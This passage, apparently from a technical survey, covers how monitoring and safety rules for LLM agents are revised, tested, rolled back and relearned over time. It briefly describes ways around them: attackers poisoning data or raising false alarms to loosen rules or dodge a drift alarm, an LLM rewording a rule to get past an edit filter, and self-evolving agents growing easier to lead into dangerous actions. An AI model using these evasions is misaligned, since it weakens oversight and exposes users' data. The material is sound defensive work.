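Some mismatches can be fixed by re-estimating a parameter instead of adding a condition. If the office's clerks now write to suppliers, for example, k can be raised from 2 to 5. This is the smallest revision and the easiest to reverse, but it cannot help if the rule counts the wrong thing. For example, if the agent has begun to share files through links, no value of k will limit that sharing.

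In that case, the company has to rebuild the state abstraction or reclassify the tool, which can make much of the old data useless. For example, the company might split the state "outside email drafted" into drafts with and without approval. If the old traces record approvals, the software can sort them into the new states and count again. Otherwise, both states start with no observations, and estimating the risk of the more dangerous one may take months.

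A formal specification needs a different kind of repair, because a change can make its requirements impossible to meet together. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies specifications made up of assumptions about how the environment behaves and guarantees about what the system must do while those assumptions hold. Software can use these to construct a controller that is correct by design. But if an assumption fails during use, the controller no longer has to meet any guarantee.

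One example is a controller that gives two devices access to a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. The specification assumes the connection is never locked, but then someone locks it. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the ban on access during a lock, so the resulting controller ignores the lock.

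A smaller change to the specification, assuming only that a locked connection will always be unlocked at some point, lets the controller keep all its guarantees by waiting. In the office example, a company might have assumed that a manager is always available to approve emails. If that turns out to be false, the company can use the weaker assumption that a manager will eventually answer. The agent can then still send every claim without making unapproved disclosures, although some emails will be late.

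Georgescu and colleagues therefore prefer repairs that keep the guarantees as strong as possible and, among those, the ones that weaken the assumptions least. One unexpected event does not show that every behavior of the environment is possible. But the preferred assumption may still be false, so the company should monitor it.

Sometimes logic cannot determine which guarantee to give up. For example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that these conditions never occur together. When they do, the guarantees conflict, and the formulas don't show which one matters more. A person who knows that running the pump could cause an explosion keeps the guarantee that it stays off. In such cases, the method returns several repairs and leaves the choice to someone who knows the domain.

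They report that, in five case studies, their method consistently found better repairs than simply deleting formulas did, and that it preserved all the original guarantees. The case studies are formal models, so they do not show how well anyone could write such a specification for an LLM agent.

### Replaying stored traces

Before enforcing a revised rule, the company can replay stored traces through the old and new versions and compare the verdicts. Replay takes little compute, and reviewers need to read only the sessions where the verdicts differ. Suppose 80 of 1,000 recent sessions reach a third external email and 5 of those reach a sixth. Raising k from 2 to 5 changes the verdict in 75 sessions. If reviewers find no violations in those 75, the violation rate among such sessions could still be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence.

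The company should test the revised rules on recent traces, to check that they fit the new behaviour, and on older traces whose tools still exist, to check that the revision hasn't broken something that still matters. It should also keep a fixed set of every known violation of its requirements, along with constructed examples, and each new version of the rules must flag all of them.

That set must be a strict condition rather than part of an average. Suppose a rule catches all 40 violations in a test and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. A new exception removes 15 of the false alarms but lets 3 violations through. F1 rises to 0.90, so a method that maximises F1 would accept the exception. ActGov avoids this by requiring a proof that the revised rules still satisfy fixed security conditions.

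Replay gives the same result every time if the predicates are ordinary code, but it can't show how the agent would react to the new rule. If the revised rule blocks the fourth step, the remaining steps in the stored trace would never have happened. The agent might have asked for approval or found another way to send the data. The company has to run the agent again to find out, and the result of that run varies by chance.

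### When a fix is only luck

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that revises the software around an LLM, including its prompts, tools and control logic. The paper measures task success rather than safety, but a safety test that reruns an agent has the same problem.

On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks in a simulated phone environment, the agent attempts six tasks. An LLM examines the failures and writes a patch, and the agent attempts the same six tasks again. The patch passes this first check if the total score rises. If the agent had a 50% chance of completing each task, a patch that did nothing would pass 39% of the time. In the experiment, 20 of 39 patches passed, so some of them probably passed by luck.

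A patch that passes is then tested on 65 different tasks. The LLM also compares the traces from before and after the patch to find the step where the agent's behaviour first diverged. If the patch changed something the agent used at that step, the LLM can classify the fix or regression as real. If the agent merely phrased a search differently, the LLM attributes the result to chance. It marks unclear cases as uncertain. This check is sensible, but an LLM can invent a plausible cause for a random change. Running both versions several times on the same tasks is more reliable, though more expensive.

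The check on the 65 additional tasks made a large difference. On one group of 112 test tasks, the original agent succeeded 51.5% of the time and the revised one 60.7%. When Park and colleagues removed the check, the revised agent succeeded only 50.0% of the time. They ran the optimisation without the check only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Choosing the best of many versions also makes the winner look better than it is. The selected version scored 72.3% on the 65 tasks but averaged 62.0% on all the test tasks, compared with 53.0% for the original agent. Part of the drop may be because the full set of tasks is harder. But with only 65 tasks, chance typically shifts a score by about 6 points, and it probably raised the highest of some 20 scores. A company that tries 20 revised rules should therefore test the winner again on traces it didn't use to choose it.

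Changes to executable code caused fewer new failures than changes to text. Code patches fixed 55% of the failed tasks and broke 8% of the successful ones, while changes to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders fixed 58% and broke 17%. In both groups, some tasks changed outcome by chance. The results suggest that a company should test a reworded warning to the LLM at least as carefully as a new check in code.

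### Staged release and rollback

A revised rule that passes these tests can run in shadow mode while the old rule stays in force. The company can then release it to a small fraction of sessions and gradually to more. If each clerk shares a memory with the agent across sessions, one session can affect the next, so the company should assign each clerk to a single version of the rule.

A small first stage limits the damage but also slows learning. Suppose the revised rule allows a disclosure in 1% of sessions. If the first stage covers 5 of the office's 100 daily sessions, the first disclosure will take about 20 days on average. If it covers all 100, there will be about one disclosure a day. A first week without a disclosure at 5% is almost no evidence of safety, because it includes at most 35 sessions.

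Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a revision goes wrong. In one run of AutoSaddler, an early version succeeded on 67.7% of the 65 tasks, but a reminder later attached to a frequently used tool reduced success to 33.8%. The system returned to the earlier version and added back only the changes that had proved useful. Later it accumulated eight reminders and prompt rules that had each seemed helpful, and success fell by 12.3 percentage points. Success recovered after the system kept only four conservative changes.

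To roll back a safety rule, the company needs the old parameters, state definitions and tool categories as well as the old text, because k = 2 means something different once shared links count as emails. If the tools have changed, the old rule may no longer work, so the company also needs a simple fallback, such as asking a person before anything leaves the office. Rollback only changes future decisions, so it can't retrieve an email that was already sent.

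### Loosening and tightening

Loosening a rule lets more actions through without a question, while tightening it stops or questions more of them. A rule that is too loose can do more harm than one that is too strict. In the office example, a clerk may have to answer an unnecessary question if the rule is too strict, but a customer's data may permanently leave the company if it is too loose.

Suppose that the company considers one disclosure as bad as 10,000 unnecessary questions, and that asking always prevents the disclosure. It should then stop asking only if the chance of a disclosure is below 1 in 10,000. To show this at 95% confidence, it needs 29,956 sessions without a disclosure. Tightening the rule can take far less evidence, since a single disclosure in 400 sessions shows, at the same confidence, that the chance is above 1 in 10,000.

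Feedback from daily use also tends to favour loosening a rule, even when the rule is right, because clerks notice unnecessary questions more readily than disclosures. An attacker can exploit this by triggering many false alarms until the company adds an exception.

This matters for automatic revision because F1 counts a false alarm and a miss equally. On the code traces, the revision removed 29 false alarms, and the revised rules missed none of 48 unsafe traces. Even if all 48 had been new to the software, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. A company could let software add alternative conditions quickly, with each one at first only triggering a question, but require human review and more data before any exception takes effect. Raising k or removing a state from the unsafe list should require the same.

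However, tighter rules also interfere with legitimate work. Under ProbGuard's strictest setting, for example, the household agent completed few tasks. Small restrictions also add up. If 30 rules each independently interrupt 1% of legitimate sessions, together they interrupt about 26%. Clerks may then approve every question without reading it, or send the data from their own mailboxes, which the agent's log doesn't cover.

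If the company tightens a rule after an incident, it should therefore set a date to review the change. Before that date, it can collect the clerks' answers to the extra questions and check a sample of them. The restriction should not expire automatically, because that would loosen the rule without evidence.

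## Comparing batch, continuous and alarm-triggered learning

A company also has to decide when its software learns new values for a rule. The software can rebuild the values on a fixed schedule, update them after every session, or keep them until a drift alarm goes off. The best choice depends mainly on how the agent changes and how soon people find out about harm.

### One change under three schedules

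Suppose the share of the invented office agent's sessions that end in an unapproved disclosure suddenly rises from 2% to 8%, and the company learns every outcome at once. For this comparison, the company tolerates a risk p of up to 5%, so the old rate is acceptable and the new one is not. It could use one of three schedules:

- Batch: every 200 sessions, the software recalculates p from the last 200.
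- Continuous: the software updates p after every session, using exponential weights with λ = 0.99.
- Alarm-triggered: the software keeps the old p until a CUSUM alarm, then estimates it from the next 200 sessions.

Before the change, the batch and continuous estimates are equally precise. The batch estimate has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or 0.0099. The exponential weights give the continuous estimate an effective sample size of 199 sessions, so its standard error is also 0.0099.

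After t sessions at the new rate, the continuous estimate is on average

0.08 − 0.06 × 0.99^t

This is within 0.02 of the new rate once 0.99^t falls below 1/3, which takes 110 sessions.

A batch estimate from m new and 200 − m old sessions averages 0.02 + 0.06 × m/200, so it needs 134 new sessions to come equally close. If the change is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rebuilds, the next rebuild comes about 100 sessions later on average, for a total of about 233.

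The CUSUM alarm comes after about 131 sessions, and collecting 200 new ones brings the total to 331.

| Schedule | Sessions until the average estimate is within 2 points of 8% | Disclosures by then | Sessions until the estimate contains no old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 233 | 19 | 300 on average |
| Continuous | 110 | 9 | Never, but the average is 7.8% after 331 |
| Alarm-triggered | 331 | 26 | 331 |

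The alarm-triggered schedule takes the longest to produce a new estimate, but the company can act before it has one. It can require confirmation for every external email as soon as the alarm sounds, after 10 or 11 disclosures. The average continuous estimate exceeds the 5% tolerance even earlier, after 69 sessions, while the batch estimate takes about 200.

Much of the batch schedule's delay comes from waiting for the next rebuild. If the software rebuilt every 50 sessions, still using the last 200, the delay would fall from 233 sessions to about 158. But no schedule gives a precise estimate this quickly. At a true rate of 8%, an estimate from 200 sessions has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so it could easily be 6% or 10%.

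### Changing one assumption at a time

If the rate never changes, alarm-triggered learning estimates it more accurately. The batch and continuous estimates keep varying by about 1 percentage point, because both discard old sessions that are still informative. A company that waits for an alarm can estimate the rate from a longer log, and 2,000 sessions reduce the standard error to 0.3 points.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared alarm-triggered and scheduled retraining of automated decision models, on data with and without drift. Without drift, the alarm-triggered system never retrained, while the scheduled one retrained three times. With drift, the alarm-triggered system had higher costs than the scheduled one under two of the three kinds of drift and lower costs under the third. When retraining had a substantial cost, the two disadvantages were no longer detectable, though the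 systems may still have differed.

Continuous learning follows slow drift most closely. Suppose the rate rises evenly from 2% to 8% over 2,000 sessions. The continuous estimate lags by about 99 sessions, or 0.3 percentage points, and the batch estimate by about 200 sessions, or 0.6 points. Both lags are smaller than the chance error. CUSUM does much worse, because its sum tends to fall until the rate passes 4.4%. Ignoring chance, the alarm comes after about 1,350 sessions, when the rate is 6%. The software then learns a rate of about 6.4% and keeps it while the true rate continues to rise.

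When outcomes are reported late, the choice of schedule matters much less. If the company learns each outcome after 30 days and the agent handles 100 sessions a day, learning starts 3,000 sessions late under every schedule. About 240 disclosures occur in that time, whereas choosing continuous over batch learning prevents at most about 10. The company would gain more from a signal that needs no report, such as the number of outside drafts without approval, than from changing its schedule.

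Late reports can also bias the estimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that late labels delay an estimate without biasing it if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the label or the model. Disclosures break this condition because nobody reports that a session was harmless. If the software counts every unreported session as safe, a continuous estimate will be too low. Batch learning handles this more easily because each rebuild can use the corrected log and leave out the last 30 days.

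A change can also end before the reports arrive. If the office agent writes to suppliers only in the last week of each month and reports take two weeks, the continuous estimate will peak in the middle of the next month, after the risky work is over. There is little evidence on how well learning methods work in this situation. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that adaptive methods usually assume immediate labels, and calls the combined effect of delay, drift and rare classes an open question. In a small simulation in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), delay clearly affected accuracy after sudden changes.

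None of these schedules works for a very rare harm. Suppose the rate of disclosures rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000 sessions. A batch of 200 sessions at the new rate contains no disclosure 92% of the time, so the batch estimate is usually zero. A single disclosure raises the batch estimate to 0.5% and the continuous estimate by about 1 percentage point, both far above the true rate of 0.04%. A CUSUM tuned to this change takes about 27,000 sessions, or nine months, to raise an alarm, and the agent makes about 11 disclosures in that time. The company therefore has to rely on a fixed requirement for such harms.

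### The same learner offline and online

Experiments on systems other than LLM agents have compared some of these schedules. Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, learned rules about measurements that change over time. The rules are in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "The oxygen reading stays above 0.285 from second 47.7 to second 59.7". Their learner combines such conditions in a decision tree that separates normal from faulty traces, then converts the tree to a formula.

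The offline version has all the traces from the start and picks the condition that best separates them at each branch. The online version receives one labelled trace at a time and reconsiders a branch only when the current tree misclassifies the new trace. It adds a condition once that condition is ahead of every alternative by more than

z / √(2n)

Here n is the number of traces that have reached the branch, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in each comparison. With 100 traces, the best condition must reduce the share of errors by 11.6 percentage points more than the next best. With 400 traces, 5.8 points are enough. When two conditions are almost equally good, the software adds one of them after a set maximum number of traces to avoid waiting too long.

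The researchers used 2,000 simulated ship tracks, half of them suspicious, and 1,200 simulated runs of an engine's fuel control system, half of them with sensor faults. In each of five rounds, they trained on four-fifths of the traces and tested on the rest.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Ship tracks: error | 0.55% on training data | 1.95% on test data |
| Ship tracks: running time | 35 s | 140 s |
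| Fuel control: test error | 2.50%, or 1.67% after simplification | 1.92% |
| Fuel control: running time | 40 s | 90 s |

The ship errors are not comparable, because a learner usually does better on its training data. The fuel errors are similar, since the difference between 1.67% and 2.50% is only two runs in test sets of 240. The online version was slower. The paper gives the slowdown on the ship data as about 2.5 times, but the stated times differ by a factor of four.

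Online learning produced useful formulas before it had processed all the data. After 420 of 1,600 ship tracks, it had a three-condition formula with an error of 2.25%. The remaining tracks added a fourth condition but made little difference. In the fuel example, the online version needed 350 runs to find a two-condition formula with a test error of 2.00%. The offline version first produced five conditions, which simplification reduced to two.

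This is good evidence that learning one trace at a time need not reduce accuracy, but these systems did not change during learning. The online version also never removes a condition. If the correct rule changed, it could only add new conditions below the old ones, which would make the formula longer.

### Schedules under real change

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 runs on changing data with a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. One dataset was artificial, and the others concerned network intrusions and loan defaults. The classifier either learned from every observation or stayed frozen between retrainings. The table shows its accuracy after the change, averaged over sudden, gradual and recurring changes.

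| Schedule | Artificial data | Network intrusions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous updates, no retraining | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |
| Frozen, retrained on a fixed schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Frozen, retrained when errors exceed a limit | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Frozen, retrained after an ADWIN alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Frozen, never retrained | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

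Continuous updates did best on all three datasets, although their lead on the loan data was only about 1 point. Adding any kind of retraining to them made no practical difference.

The alarm-triggered schedules performed poorly partly because Dasari allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run. With fast retraining, the error limit triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. When the data alternated between two patterns, both triggered schedules did slightly better than the fixed schedule, but the error limit's advantage was not statistically significant.

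These results are strong evidence against relying on a poorly calibrated alarm when retraining is limited. They matter less for the office agent's p, because recalculating a fraction takes almost no computation. The experiments also provided every label immediately, which is the best case for continuous learning. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only after detected drift was about as accurate as retraining at every interval. The fixed schedule in that study had no advantage from a limited retraining budget.

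### What is known about LLM agents

No published study appears to have made a controlled comparison of batch, continuous and alarm-triggered learning of safety rules for LLM agents. The closest experiments vary something other than when the rules are learned.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LLM to block tool calls that break a written policy. They compared two ten-round training runs, one with a fixed collection of attack strategies and one that added new strategies after each round. Adding strategies reduced the success rate of attacks on familiar kinds of task by 24.1%, to 8.22%, but raised the share of harmless sessions with a blocked call by 0.75 percentage points. This shows the value of new attacks, but it does not compare batch with continuous learning, because both runs learned in batches.

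*AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes or refines rules after each incident. Over three rounds of similar tasks, the number of rules settled at 9 for a code agent, 11 for a household agent and 6 for an agent that operates a computer, and incidents fell sharply. The test did not compare learning after each incident with any other schedule, and the kinds of task did not change.

An agent can become less safe even when it learns offline. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that had built up a memory from past tasks. Their safety declined on several benchmarks, and all the tested models became easier to lead into physically dangerous actions. These agents were learning how to do tasks, so the result doesn't show how learning offline would affect safety rules.

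### Computing, audits and manipulated data

Computing costs barely affect the choice for simple counts, but they matter when an LLM has to write rules or a company has to train a classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail that the security company Sangfor retrains when its staff confirm a new threat. One update takes 16 to 24 hours and about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the comparison is with the company's own earlier process.

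Slow training can also disrupt a fixed schedule. In Dasari's experiments, a retraining took 520 steps, including deployment, but the schedule called for one every 500 steps. Because only one could run at a time, the software skipped every second scheduled retraining.

A batch rule is the easiest to audit, since a reviewer can examine one version and the log it was learned from. A continuous rule may have a different value in every session, so the company must store each value with the decision it affected. For p, this adds one number per session. If an LLM rewrites the rules themselves after every report, reviewers have far more to read.

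Exponential weights also make the result depend on the order of sessions. Suppose p starts at 2% and the next 200 sessions contain 4 disclosures. The continuous estimate ends at 0.8% if the disclosures come in the first four sessions and at 4.2% if they come in the last four. The batch estimate is 2% in both cases. Kim and colleagues rebuild LiSA's broad rules from all past reports for a similar reason. They say that only adding new rules would leave overlapping ones in memory and make the result depend increasingly on the order of the reports.

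None of the schedules protects the company from manipulated data. If p is 8%, an attacker who can make the office agent run harmless tasks can reduce the continuous estimate to 2% with 138 of them in a row. In batch learning, the attacker needs 150 of the 200 sessions, only slightly more. The main advantage of batch learning is that a person can inspect the data before the new value takes effect.

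Alarm-triggered learning has two weaknesses. An attacker who raises the violation rate only from 2% to 4% may avoid the alarm for a long time, because the sum still tends to fall. An attacker can also trigger the alarm with five violations in a row, then supply harmless sessions while the software collects its 200 new ones. The company should keep the stricter rule in force until someone has checked the new sessions.

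### The strongest case for each schedule

The case for batch learning is strongest when changes have known dates and mistakes have serious consequences. If the provider announces a new LLM, the company can test it, collect new sessions and review the revised rules before release. Batch learning also suits disclosures that people report weeks later.

Continuous learning is best for a single value that changes often and the software can measure immediately, such as the number of emails per session. It needs no alarm threshold and follows slow changes well. Dasari's results support using it under these conditions, but they do not show that an LLM should rewrite whole rules after every session.

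The case for alarm-triggered learning is strongest when the agent is stable for long periods and each revision requires expensive training or review. The company can then estimate p from a long log and still restrict the agent quickly when something changes. To do this, it needs an alarm tuned to the changes that matter and a separate check for slow drift.

### Mixed designs

A company can use different schedules for different parts of a rule. In the office example, people could review the states and tool categories once a month, while the software updates the transition probabilities after every session. This avoids learning new states from a handful of cases, but the session updates cannot correct a badly chosen state.

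LiSA similarly updates the evidence for a broad rule when feedback arrives on a case where the rule was used, but it rebuilds the set of rules only at the end of the day. That evidence carries over only if the rebuild leaves the rule's wording unchanged. Likewise, when the company splits a state, the office software shouldn't carry over the old total, because it doesn't belong to either new state.

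Another option is to let the software learn continuously but only propose changes. *AutoSpec* can support this periodic maintenance with labels that accumulate while the agent runs. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the active policy is a frozen copy. Developers refine a separate copy and test it on examples that did not motivate the change. They then review it and release it gradually, and if it fails, the active policy stays unchanged.

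*Enmo Safety* (2026) limits each proposal to one small edit, such as adding a text pattern or changing a threshold. The software stores every applied edit as a new version with its reason, evidence and test scores, and it exactly reverses any edit it rejects. It also refuses text with phrases such as "always comply". This check is easy to get around, because an LLM can weaken a rule using different wording, and the software also permits edits that remove a pattern.

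In principle, a fixed schedule and an alarm also work well together. In the example with a sudden rise to 8%, the alarm would trigger extra confirmations after about 131 sessions, and the next scheduled rebuilds would correct p. The rebuilds would also follow a slow change that the alarm missed. Dasari suggests testing this combination but did not include it in the experiments.

Human approval can add more delay than any of the learning methods. If the company reviews proposals once a week, a change waits 350 sessions on average, during which the agent makes about 28 disclosures at a rate of 8%. The company can avoid most of this delay by raising p immediately and requiring approval only to lower it. However, p will then drift upwards by chance, because the software keeps every temporary peak in the estimate. Each review should therefore reset p to the current estimate if the evidence supports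 that.
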